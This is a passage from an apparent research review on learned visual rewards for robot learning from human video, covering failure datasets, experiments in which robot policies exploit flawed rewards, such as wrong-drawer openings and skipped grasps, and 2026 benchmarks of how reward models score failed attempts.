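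The hidden Markov model could also explain part of the result. It estimates from its training data how likely a change to "finished" is at each frame. Incomplete recordings add unfinished frames but no changes, so leaving them out raises this estimate and makes the system more likely to report completion in any recording. That would also improve results on complete recordings and worsen them on incomplete ones, but it does not readily explain why results worsened most for two of the six actions. The experiment also does not show which wrong features the network used, and both the data and the network are small by current standards.

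#### Counting incomplete clips

*Action Completion* (2018), by the same researchers, extended the work to 16 actions and added clips from two general collections of action videos. This required checking whether each action was completed, which produced a count of completed actions that EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D lack.

| Collection | Actions checked | Clips | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB | Catching, drinking, picking up, pouring, throwing | 494 | 93.5% |
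| UCF101 | Four sports actions, blowing out candles | 650 | 80.5% |
| RGBD-AC | Six actions, with arranged failures | 414 | 50.5% |

The proportion of incomplete clips varies greatly between actions. All 99 catching clips in HMDB were complete, but 22 of its 98 picking-up clips were not. In UCF101, 50 of the 109 clips of people blowing out candles were incomplete. Some of these clips may stop before the last flame goes out, which would be a clip-boundary problem rather than a failed attempt. Either way, a method that treats the last frame of every candle clip as its goal would often learn from frames in which candles are still burning.

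The new system estimates when an action is completed by combining predictions from every frame. Frames that the network judges unfinished predict only that completion comes later, while finished frames are used to estimate how long ago it happened. The system placed completion within one second of the observer's mark in 89% of clips and within half a second in 74%. It classified 85.6% of frames correctly in complete clips and 96.1% in incomplete ones. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because every frame of an incomplete clip is unfinished, so a system that never reported completion would classify all of them correctly. More than half of the incomplete clips come from RGBD-AC, which the researchers filmed in one place from a single viewpoint.

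A later version, *Weakly-Supervised Completion Moment Detection using Temporal Attention* (2019), describes a model that learns to find the moment of completion from labels that show only whether the action was completed in each clip. This method would not work with success-only data, because every clip would have the same label.

### Accidents in home videos

Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) argued in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* that people in ordinary action videos are usually competent, which biases the data towards success. To find failures that nobody had staged for a dataset, they collected 20,338 clips from "fail" compilations on YouTube, such as one of a person who tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. Workers marked the moment when things started to go wrong, and typically agreed to within about half a second. In the main test, models classify one-second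 excerpts as intentional, unintentional or the transition between them.

In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) later improved the results with a network that relates each excerpt to the rest of the video.

| Model | Excerpts classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Amount of motion only | 44.0% |
| Network trained from scratch on the labelled accidents | 59.4% |
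| Network pretrained on Kinetics, then trained on the labelled accidents | 64.0% |
| Epstein and Vondrick's network | 77.9% |

Kinetics is a large collection of labelled, mostly successful actions. Epstein and Vondrick take their result as evidence that models need examples of failure in order to learn about goals. However, the Kinetics model in the table had also trained on the labelled accidents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing failures. The network in the third row had the same labels as Epstein and Vondrick's model and scored 18.5 points lower, which suggests that the wider context accounted for most of the difference.

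Context may also provide a shortcut. *Memory-augmented Dense Predictive Coding for Video Representation Learning* (2020) describes each video in the dataset as having one failure in the middle. Intentional excerpts therefore come early and unintentional ones late, so a network that can work out an excerpt's position could classify it without recognising the accident. When the task was to locate the failure to within a second, the Kinetics model did better, at 75.9% against 72.4%.

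A second experiment in *Learning Goals from Failure* tested whether the networks' features reveal what people were trying to do. Workers described the goal and what went wrong, and the researchers trained a simple readout to predict the subject, verb and object of each description. The first guess was right for 36.3% of words with Epstein and Vondrick's features, 30.0% with Kinetics features and 30.4% with an untrained network's features. This result supports their claim more directly, because the Kinetics features were learned from successful actions and did no better than the untrained network's. But when any of the top five guesses counted, the Kinetics features were slightly ahead, at 63.2% against 62.3%.

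Most of these accidents are also far from near-misses. The amount of motion alone raises accuracy well above chance, but a drawer left ajar involves no sudden movement.

### Mistakes in step-by-step tasks

Head-mounted cameras have also recorded people making mistakes as they follow instructions, and this footage looks more like EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D. In *HoloAssist* (2023), one person carries out a physical task while another helps and corrects them. The mistakes include putting a battery in upside down.

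*Technical Report for Egocentric Mistake Detection for the HoloAssist Challenge* (Patsch, Zakour and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of a competition on this footage. All figures below are percentages.

| System | Correct actions accepted | Mistakes caught | Alarms that were real mistakes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS (first place) | 60 | 63 | 8 | 57 |
| Patsch and colleagues (second place) | 91 | 21 | 11 | 55 |
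| GazeCompl (2024) | 92 | 9 | 6 | 51 |

The F1 scores in this table match a formula that averages precision across correct and mistaken actions, averages recall in the same way, and combines the two averages. Random alarms would score about 50 on that formula, so the winner's 57 is a smaller advance than the original baseline of 35.1 suggests. The winner's other figures imply that only about 5% of the actions were mistakes, so its alarms were right 8% of the time, compared with 5% for random alarms.

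The two leading systems have similar scores but would produce very different rewards. The winner would reward 37% of mistakes and fail to reward 40% of correct actions. The runner-up would reward 79% of mistakes but rarely fail to reward a correct action.

*CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) contains 384 recordings, totalling 94.5 hours, of people in real kitchens who sometimes follow a recipe correctly and sometimes introduce errors. About 5,300 steps are labelled. The errors include skipping steps or doing them in the wrong order, which a reward for a single action would not have to detect. *Modeling Multiple Normal Action Representations for Error Detection in Procedural Tasks* (2025) excludes those two types from its evaluation to concentrate on how people carry out each step. Its evaluation is therefore closer to the problem of near-misses, although mistakes in carrying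 out a step can also be obvious at a glance.

### Why a recognition score does not determine a reward's quality

A weak success detector can still be a useful reward if its errors are random. Let $t$ be the probability that it accepts a successful attempt and $f$ the probability that it accepts a failed one. If a robot's behaviour succeeds with probability $s$, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=f+s\,(t-f)$$

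This rises with $s$ whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. Balanced accuracy is $(t+1-f)/2$, so the 62% that Du and colleagues measured corresponds to $t-f=0.24$. A robot that raises its success rate by ten percentage points would receive 0.024 more reward per attempt on average. That signal is weak, but over enough attempts it favours the higher success rate.

The formula assumes that all failures have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a detector accepts every success and rejects every failure except a drawer left ajar. If ajar drawers make up 4% of the failures in a test set, its balanced accuracy is 98%. A robot that closes the drawer properly 60% of the time, and otherwise fails in ways the detector rejects, earns 0.6 per attempt. If it learns to give the drawer a quick push that always leaves it ajar, it earns 1 per attempt. Training with this detector would therefore teach the robot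 to fail, while training with one that has 62% balanced accuracy and random errors would not.

A test could reveal this weakness by reporting how often a model mistakes each kind of failure for success. It would count near-misses separately and match them to successes that end with the hand in the same place. None of the scores above are broken down this way. Du and colleagues call for a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before anyone uses their detector as a reward.

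## What happened when robots were trained on these rewards

Verghese and Atkeson let a real robot practise with two rewards learned from human video. One improved the robot's performance on every task, and the other usually made it worse.

### Nine runs with each reward

The robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, had three tasks: opening a microwave, folding a square cloth corner to corner, and wiping coffee grounds off a counter into a bin. For each task, Verghese and Atkeson trained a starting policy to imitate 10 demonstrations. They then froze this policy, and the robot learned corrections to it by reinforcement learning. Each run had 100 practice attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes, followed by 20 test attempts.

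One reward was the released version of VIP, which Ma and colleagues had trained on Ego4D. The other was Verghese and Atkeson's Motion Prediction Reward, which scores whether objects move as they do in human videos. For this reward, they trained a separate model for each task on clips from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS whose labels matched the task. Both rewards were therefore trained on footage of mostly successful actions.

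The table gives success rates in percent. It also includes the individual results, since only one set fits the published averages and standard deviations with 20 test attempts per run.

| Task | Starting policy | Motion reward | Its three runs | VIP | Its three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45 | 76.7 | 60, 70, 100 | 23.3 | 0, 10, 60 |
| Fold cloth | 45 | 73.3 | 65, 75, 80 | 8.3 | 0, 0, 25 |
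| Wipe counter | 40 | 56.7 | 45, 55, 70 | 21.7 | 10, 25, 30 |

All nine runs with the motion reward ended with a higher success rate than the starting policy, and eight of the nine with VIP ended with a lower one. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate (a measured 45% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 68%), so the smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement. But the difference between the two rewards is too consistent to be due to chance.

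On the microwave task, the robot's success rate with VIP sometimes rose during practice and then fell just as quickly. Longer practice may reduce the problem. In simulation, where each run lasted 300,000 steps instead of about 15,000, VIP did as well as the motion reward at opening a cabinet but still did worse at opening a microwave.

### The missed handle and the skipped grasp

In one failed attempt to open the microwave, the gripper missed the handle but the arm still pulled back as if it were opening the door. VIP gave this attempt some positive reward, and the value function learned from VIP's rewards still predicted a moderate value after the miss. The motion reward was zero for this attempt, and the value function learned from it dropped when the gripper missed.

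The movement is close to that of a success, but the failure is much easier to see than the two-centimetre gap in the drawer example because the whole microwave door is in the wrong place. It is therefore hard to attribute VIP's error to a detail too small to see.

In the cloth task, the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners of the folded cloth. In one run, the robot learned to skip grasping the first corner, move straight to the opposite corner and stop there. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that VIP had captured the robot's position in the goal image but not the folded cloth. A reward based on distance to a goal image gives no separate credit for grasping, so the robot isn't penalized for skipping the grasp if the final view scores well enough.

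These are two selected episodes, and Verghese and Atkeson do not report how often failed attempts scored highly. They think such false rewards probably caused the sudden drops in performance.

### Why an object that stays still earns nothing

The motion reward uses a network that predicts where points on an object will move next, given the current image, the points' positions and the fraction of the task's time that has passed. Software then tracks the same points in the robot's video, and the reward compares the two movements:

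$$r_t=\sum_{p}\max\left(\frac{\Delta p_t^{\rm pred}\cdot\Delta p_t^{\rm track}}{\|\Delta p_t^{\rm pred}\|\,\|\Delta p_t^{\rm track}\|},\;0\right)$$

$\Delta p_t^{\rm pred}$ is the predicted movement of point $p$ between two frames, and $\Delta p_t^{\rm track}$ is its actual movement. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the point moves in the predicted direction, 0.5 if it is 60 degrees off, and negative if it moves backwards. The maximum replaces negative values with 0. The implementation scales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

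The sum covers only points on the objects relevant to the task, so the arm's own movement doesn't count. When the gripper misses the handle, the points on the microwave do not move, so there is no movement to match the prediction. The fraction then becomes zero divided by zero, which the software has to treat as zero.

The formula separates failures from successes much better when the object never moved than when it stopped slightly short. It compares directions and ignores distances, so a drawer that closes most of the way earns reward at every step until it stops, and one that closes fully earns only a few more steps of reward.

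Verghese and Atkeson also found that the robot could exploit their reward. Completing a task ended the attempt, so the robot avoided finishing and kept moving the objects to collect more reward. They solved this by subtracting one from the reward at every step, which made it a penalty between −1 and 0. A robot that leaves a drawer ajar then receives the full penalty at every step until time runs out, while shutting the drawer ends the penalties. But this fix requires something other than the human video to end the attempt when the task is complete.

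The motion reward also depends less on clip boundaries than VIP does, because it has no goal frame. Verghese and Atkeson trimmed parts of clips where the relevant objects were out of view and removed frames in which no point moved by at least half a pixel. This would exclude some idle endings, though a head-mounted camera is rarely that still. Where a clip ends still affects the time fraction the network receives, because a later ending lowers that fraction for every earlier moment.

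### Where VIP worked

Ma and colleagues had obtained much better results with VIP on a Franka arm. They collected about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and trained policies on these recordings without any practice. Their method, reward-weighted regression, is a form of imitation that gives some recorded actions more influence than others:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\tau R)\,\log\pi(a\mid\phi(o))\right]$$

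The policy $\pi$ learns to choose the recorded action $a$ given view $o$, and $R$ is how much closer to the goal the robot got after that action. The constant $\tau$ sets how much the reward matters. If $\tau$ is zero, every action has the same weight and the method becomes ordinary imitation. The table shows success rates over 10 attempts.

| Task | Imitation with VIP's image features | Weighted by VIP's reward | Imitation with R3M's image features | Weighted by R3M's reward |
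|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place toy melon on plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

For the drawer task, Ma and colleagues deliberately mixed 10 successful demonstrations with 20 failures. VIP's reward raised success from 50% to 100%, evidently by giving more weight to useful actions. An attempt counted as a success once the drawer was closed far enough for its spring to load, so the robot did not have to push it fully shut.

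In some trials, the robot failed to close the drawer all the way or to pick up the edge of the towel, then tried again and succeeded. Ma and colleagues saw this with VIP's reward but not with R3M's. The retries are encouraging because an unfinished closing is the failure at issue. But the robot no longer used VIP's reward after training, and its policy could simply have learned to push whenever it saw an open drawer. The retries are therefore evidence that the reward weighted the training data usefully, and only indirect evidence that VIP can recognise a failed ending.

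The two folding tasks are similar, yet success with VIP was 90% in one study and 8.3% in the other. One important difference is that the robot in the first study could not search for high scores, because its policy only reweighted actions from demonstrations in which people had guided the arm to pick up the towel. If VIP also gave a high score to skipping the grasp in that study, the error would have had no effect, because no demonstration skipped the grasp. Verghese and Atkeson's robot could learn to skip it through practice.

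Search does not always cause VIP to fail, however. In a simulated kitchen, Ma and colleagues used a planner that tries many sequences of actions and picks those with the best final score. Success with VIP rose to 44% as the planner tried more sequences, while other image encoders often did worse because the planner found high-scoring views that did not complete the task.

More recently, the self-improvement system from *Learning from Failure* (2026) raised average success from 40% to 81% on seven real tasks with two kinds of robot. However, it uses its value model to choose a correction after a known failure, which is easier than deciding whether an attempt failed.

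### PROGRESSOR and failed demonstrations

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a reward on EPIC-KITCHENS and tested it with demonstrations that included missed handles. Their network receives an initial frame $o_i$, a current frame $o_j$ and a goal frame $o_g$ from the same video, and learns to estimate how far along the current frame is:

$$\delta=\frac{|j-i|}{|g-i|}$$

A frame halfway between the other two therefore gets 0.5. The network outputs an average estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which expresses its uncertainty. The reward is

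$$r=\mu-\alpha\,\mathcal{H}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the estimate, which increases with $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Uncertain estimates therefore earn less. As additional negatives, the researchers replaced some current frames with frames from other videos and trained the network to give them −1. These negatives teach it to reject unrelated scenes, but they are not failed attempts at the same task.

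PROGRESSOR's initial and goal frames could be up to 2,000 frames apart, far longer than a typical action in EPIC-KITCHENS. The goals therefore don't seem to be tied to the ends of individual action clips, and the results provide little evidence about the effect of clip boundaries.

#### Half the demonstrations failed

For the real-robot tests, the researchers recorded 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations of each task with a UR5 arm.

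| Task | What happened in the failed demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Open drawer | The gripper missed the handle by a few centimetres |
| Close drawer | The gripper missed the drawer by a few centimetres |
| Push block to a cup | The block stopped halfway |
| Pick up and place a cup | The gripper missed the cup by a few centimetres and stayed there |

Ayalew and colleagues trained policies by weighted imitation, as Ma and colleagues had, and tested each one 20 times. In the published version, they retrained VIP and R3M on the same part of EPIC-KITCHENS to make the comparison fair. PROGRESSOR had the highest average success rate, and its advantage was clearest in opening the drawer and pushing the block. Its progress estimates for failed attempts at pushing the block also differed more clearly from those for successful ones.

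This is good evidence that a reward pretrained on ordinary human video can detect some failures. The missed drawer handle is nearly the same mistake as the missed microwave handle. PROGRESSOR and the retrained VIP used the same footage, so a lack of failures in that footage can't by itself explain VIP's lower performance.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from judging progress. Each recorded action was weighted by $\exp(0.1\,r)$, so at equal uncertainty an estimate of 1 gives only about 11% more weight than an estimate of 0. Reducing $\sigma$ tenfold raises the reward by 0.92, almost as much as going from no progress to completion. The reward may therefore have favoured views with low uncertainty, even if they showed little progress. The failures also left the object untouched or well short of its goal, so they don't test whether the reward detects subtler failures, such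 as a drawer left ajar.

#### Lowering the scores of the robot's own attempts

PROGRESSOR has a second defence, called push-back, for robots that learn by practice. Whenever the reward network is updated, it also trains on frames from the robot's recent attempts. For a robot frame with current estimate $\mu'$, the new target is

$$\mu_{\rm target}=\beta\mu',\qquad \beta=0.9$$

If a drawer left ajar scores 0.95, the first target is about 0.86, and seven full corrections would bring the score below 0.5. Training on the expert videos continues during these corrections, so views that resemble the videos can keep their high scores.

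Push-back could correct a false reward without anyone labelling the failure. But it also lowers the scores of successful attempts, much as Rank2Reward treats frames from successful robot attempts as negatives. In a simulated task where the arm only had to reach a position, performance peaked early and then declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back had begun to penalise good behaviour.

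PROGRESSOR used push-back only in simulation, where it pretrained the network on 100 successful robot demonstrations per task instead of human video. Push-back considerably improved results on the door-opening and hammering tasks. Without it, PROGRESSOR still beat the other methods on drawer opening and reaching. The door and hammer results suggest that a reward trained only on successes can fall short even when the robot is the same in training and in use.

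### When success and failure rise together

Training on a reward can raise a robot's success rate while also training it to fail. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticHack* with a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained policies in simulation against fixed visual rewards and used the simulator's records to check which drawer had moved. They counted a failure as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further.

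They compared these rewards with one based on the middle drawer's true position, and ran some of the resulting policies on a real Franka arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
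| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| True drawer position | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Robometer could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures. It gave a random success a higher score than a random wrong-drawer failure 54% of the time, which is close to chance. It still passed a standard accuracy check, with 85% across all failures, because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to reject. Training with Robometer also appeared to have worked when judged only by the success rate.

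Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes became more common. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the starting policy. The best possible policy then produces outcome $c$ with probability

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where $p_0(c)$ is its probability under the starting policy. If the penalty is strong, so that the policy changes little, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both increased at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

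The same calculation applies to a drawer left ajar. Suppose a shut drawer scores 0.9, a drawer left ajar 0.7 and an attempt that barely moves it 0.1, and that the starting policy produces these outcomes 20%, 20% and 60% of the time:

| Strength of optimisation, $1/\beta$ | Shut | Ajar | Barely moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

The near-miss gets a lower reward than success, but it still becomes more common at first and declines only when optimisation is stronger. If its reward were 0.95 instead of 0.7, it would make up 62% of attempts at the highest optimisation strength shown.

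Robometer's training data include failed robot attempts, so adding failures does not by itself prevent this problem. The failures have to include the kind that the reward scores like successes. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

#### LIV and the wrong cube

Another experiment used LIV, which is more closely connected to success-only human video. Ma and colleagues trained it on EPIC-KITCHENS. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a blue cube stood nearby. Training changed only which of 24 fixed random inputs the policy used, and LIV scored how well the final image matched the instruction.

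When Luo and colleagues trained policies on LIV's reward, successes fell from 81 to 16 out of 256 tests (four runs of 64), while stacks of the blue cube, which was the wrong one, rose from 72 to 177. LIV's average score improved in every run. When they trained on the true outcome instead, successes rose to 226, but LIV's average score fell. LIV therefore gave higher average scores to the policies that usually stacked the wrong cube than to those that usually stacked the right one.

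The robot completed the stack, but with the wrong cube. This is a serious failure of a reward pretrained on human video, though not specifically a failure to recognise incomplete actions. LIV may have linked the word "red" poorly to the object, or it may have scored an unfamiliar robot scene incorrectly.

#### Repairing the reward

For Robometer, Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no outcome labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned much less, because the new images showed it where it had started. The starting policy's wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.19 instead of 0.61, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared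 with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward, and succeeded about as often. The fix would not help with a middle drawer left ajar, because the images would still show the named drawer almost where the task requires it to be.

Their test for such problems applies more widely. Before training, a researcher can run the starting policy, label its attempts by kind of failure, and check whether any kind scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. In all nine of their main comparisons, it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

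### Other explanations for VIP's failures

The embodiment gap probably contributed to VIP's poor results in Verghese and Atkeson's experiment. VIP was trained on human hands but had to score images dominated by a robot arm, while the motion reward depended only on objects. When Verghese and Atkeson removed the object masks from their method, its reward became noisier and the simulated robot learned more slowly. But removing the masks also removed the correction for camera movement during training, so the test does not isolate the effect of ignoring the arm.

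The need for push-back in PROGRESSOR's simulations suggests that errors of this general kind also occur without an embodiment gap. Training a reward model on robot data does not guarantee a better reward either. In the simulated microwave task, learning was slower with RoboReward, which was trained on labelled robot recordings, than with VIP. However, VIP had the advantage of giving feedback at every step, while RoboReward gave it only at the end.

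The choice of goal image explains the skipped grasp particularly well. The goal showed the arm above the folded cloth, so moving the arm there made the current image more like the goal even though the cloth was still flat. Almost any comparison of whole images could have this effect, even if VIP had not learned that human clips end with a hand in a certain place. The skipped grasp is therefore weak evidence that VIP learned an end-of-clip cue from Ego4D.

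Researchers could test this without more robot practice by rescoring the recorded attempts with different goal images. If a goal image with the arm out of view removed the false reward, the original goal image would be the main problem. Verghese and Atkeson report no such test. Ma and colleagues averaged the goal representation over the final frames of all their demonstrations, which may have reduced the influence of any one arm position.

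Verghese and Atkeson point out that they compared a task-specific model with a general one. The motion reward learned from clips of the task at hand and relied on separate pretrained systems to find and track objects, while VIP used one network for all tasks and received only a goal image. The motion reward's advantage might have been smaller if VIP had been trained on microwave clips alone, or if one motion model had covered every task. But generality doesn't fully explain VIP's weaker results, because PROGRESSOR is also general and outperformed a version of VIP trained on the same footage.

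The motion reward and VIP both learned from mostly successful human actions, so success-only data cannot explain the difference between them. Such data may still have made VIP's error possible, because nothing in VIP's training required it to give a low score to an arm that completes the movement without moving the object. The motion reward's design let it avoid the missed-handle error without an example of that failure.

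### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied the proportion of failed attempts in the human video while keeping the method and the amount of footage the same. One way to do this would be to train one reward on successful clips and another on a mixture of successes and failures, then have the same robot practise with each. Heidarivincheh and colleagues did something similar for recognising completion in human video, but apparently no one has published such a comparison for robot rewards.

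Two recent projects are related. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) combines human video with training on failed robot executions, but it does so to build a world model, which predicts how a robot's actions will change a scene. It tests the benefits of human data and failure-aware training separately. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) teaches a humanoid robot from a single video of a failed human attempt, using the part of the movement before the failure. It shows that a failed attempt can contain useful instruction, but it does not measure how adding failures to a large collection of successes would change a visual reward.

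## How current reward models score failed attempts

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 compare many models on the same recorded failures, most of which come from robots' real attempts to complete a task. Most of the tested models were trained on robot recordings or general web data, and none were trained only on Ego4D, EPIC-KITCHENS or Something-Something. The results can therefore show whether the models still reward failed attempts, but not whether success-only human clips cause this.

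### Motion without its effect

Liang and colleagues built the larger test of reward models, RRM-Bench-1K, from recordings of learned policies on real robots. It contains 1,117 videos of 52 tasks, performed by five kinds of robot and filmed by up to three cameras. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot met a condition of the task and when a condition it had met no longer held. Rules then converted these marks into a score for the state of the task at every moment.

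One part of the benchmark, the Action-Effect suite, pairs successes with attempts that make similar movements but don't produce the intended effect. For example, a robot wipes a table with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip. A model passes if it gives the successful attempt the higher score, whatever scale it uses. The researchers scored these attempts only from camera views that show the effect, so a hidden outcome can't explain the errors. They also had to search for such cases because ordinary recordings contain few of them, so the results don't show how often a robot would earn an undeserved reward in normal practice.

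In one video, a robot goes through the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine models for this video. Six of the models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their score after the failed watering.

### Measuring false credit

A single video proves little, so Liang and colleagues also measured false credit, the share of failed attempts that score as well as a typical success. Let $s_i$ be the final score of failed attempt $i$, and $m_i$ the median final score of the fully completed attempts at the same task. For $N$ failed attempts,

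$$\text{false credit}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge m_i]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose five successful drawer closings score 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. A drawer left ajar then receives false credit if it scores 0.86, but not if it scores 0.84.

A model whose scores were unrelated to the outcome would have a false credit of about 50%, since a random score is as likely to fall above the median as below it. If the score tracked only how much of the video had played, every attempt would end at the same value and false credit would be 100%.

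The researchers calculated the measure on 34 failed attempts. Some come from the Action-Effect suite and others from a suite in which the robot breaks a condition of the instruction, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. The researchers don't give separate figures for the two suites.

| Model | False credit | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | Outcomes of attempts and human ratings of action quality |
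| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | General-purpose training |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | General-purpose training |
| Robometer | 9% | Successful and failed robot attempts, and human video including EPIC-KITCHENS |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | General-purpose training |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | Robot video with annotated failures and recoveries |
| TOPReward | 56% | No reward training; uses a general-purpose model's probabilities |
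| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 56% | Pairs of moments, with keyframes marked by people |
| LRM-8B, progress version | 56% | Frame order in successful robot, human and simulated episodes |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | Frame order in successful robot and human clips, including Ego4D |

With only 34 attempts, a measured 3% could reflect a true rate of up to about 15%, and a measured 50% could reflect anything from about 32% to 68%. The order of the first five models therefore means little, but the gap between them and the other five is too large to be chance. The models at 50% and 56% did no better on these failures than random scores would. VLAC-8B did worse than random, which suggests that the failures resembled what it had learned to score highly.

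Liang and colleagues repeated the calculation for 33 attempts that ended with none of the task completed, some of which may also be in the near-miss set. GPT-6.1 Sol gave false credit to 15% of them, Flora-Rewarder to 18% and Robometer to 21%. These differences amount to only a few attempts, but they give no sign that the better models are especially prone to crediting motion without effect.

### Comparing models by their training data

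If success-only data were the main cause of false credit, models also trained on failures should give less of it. The table partly supports this. Robometer and Flora-Rewarder had information about failed attempts and gave little false credit, while LRM-8B and VLAC-8B were trained on successes and gave a lot. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Robometer has only four billion parameters. But VLAC-Cut was trained on annotated failures and still scored no better than chance on this measure. Robometer's result also shows that a model trained partly on ordinary human video can still reject most of these failures.

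For the progress version of LRM-8B, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (*Large Reward Models*, 2026) took frames from 11 evenly spaced moments in each successful episode and labelled them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the last frame always counts as complete. Two of their 24 data sources, HOI4D and EgoDex, are first-person human video. This training is close to the method at issue, but the model's output stayed the same at 73% of the moments when the state of the task changed. Its high false credit may simply mean that it gives many different views the same score.

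TOPReward's results further weaken the case that the time labels are to blame. TOPReward scores an attempt by the probability that an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B assigns to the task being complete. LRM-8B is a further-trained version of the same model, and both gave false credit to 56% of the failures. However, Liang and colleagues rescaled TOPReward's scores between a minimum and a maximum. If they did this within each video, any attempt whose raw score peaked at the end would receive the top score, even if it had failed.

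#### VLAC and the last five percent

VLAC-8B has the highest false credit and the clearest connection to clip boundaries. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of public robot recordings. They describe every training clip as a successful and efficient performance of its task. The model compares two frames and estimates how much of the remaining task lies between them. For frames $i$ and $i+\Delta t$ in a clip of $T$ frames, the label is

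$$c=\frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In the 40-frame clip, the drawer is two centimetres open at frame 28 and shut at frame 30, and the hand is out of view by frame 38. Closing the last two centimetres counts as 2/12, or 17%, of what remained at frame 28, while withdrawing the hand counts as 8/10, or 80%, of what remained at frame 30.

VLAC is also trained to predict whether a task is done. Zhai and colleagues label frames before 80% of the clip as "not done" and frames after 95% as "done". They can't locate completion exactly, so they leave out the frames in between. In the drawer clip, frames 30 and 31 are labeled "not done" even though the drawer is shut. Only frames 39 and 40, with the hand gone, are labeled "done". Leaving out the frames between the two cutoffs protects against small timing errors, but it can't correct the labels in a clip that continues well after completion.

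VLAC's training includes negative examples, but none of them shows a failed attempt. Zhai and colleagues reverse the order of frames, pair clips with the wrong instruction, and assign zero progress to frames that look almost identical. Still, the 72% result does not measure how well the "done" label works, because Liang and colleagues scored VLAC by adding up its progress estimates.

Zhai and colleagues also trained a version without Ego4D, which gives a more direct comparison. They tested both versions on RoboFAC, a collection of successful and failed robot attempts. The table shows the correlation between the order of a model's scores and the order of the frames, where 1 means the score rises throughout.

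| Version | Successful videos | Failed videos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Ego4D | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| With Ego4D | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Without Ego4D, given one example | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| With Ego4D, given one example | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Adding human video made the failed attempts easier to distinguish from the successes. This counts against the claim that more success-only human footage makes a reward model worse at recognising failure. But the extra footage also greatly increased the amount of training data, so the result doesn't show what an equal amount of footage that included failures would have done.

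The measure is also of little use for assessing near-misses, because a drawer that slides smoothly towards its frame and stops just short would produce a steadily rising score. The advantage disappears on another measure from the same test. When given no example, the version trained on Ego4D classified 22% of steps in failed videos as backward, compared with 14% in successful ones. The figures for the version trained without Ego4D were 34% and 26%, so the difference was eight points for both versions.

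VLAC has nevertheless worked as a reward. In four real-world tasks, Zhai and colleagues used it to raise robots' success rates from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice attempts.

### Ranking attempts and rewarding each step

The best models' final scores are already good enough to choose among finished attempts. Liang and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks. The attempt with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was also the most complete 85% of the time, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder, 38% for TOPReward and 44% for a random choice. The researchers also ranked all attempts together and kept the top tenth. Every attempt Robometer selected was fully completed, as were 93% of those RoboReward selected, compared with 47% for a random selection.

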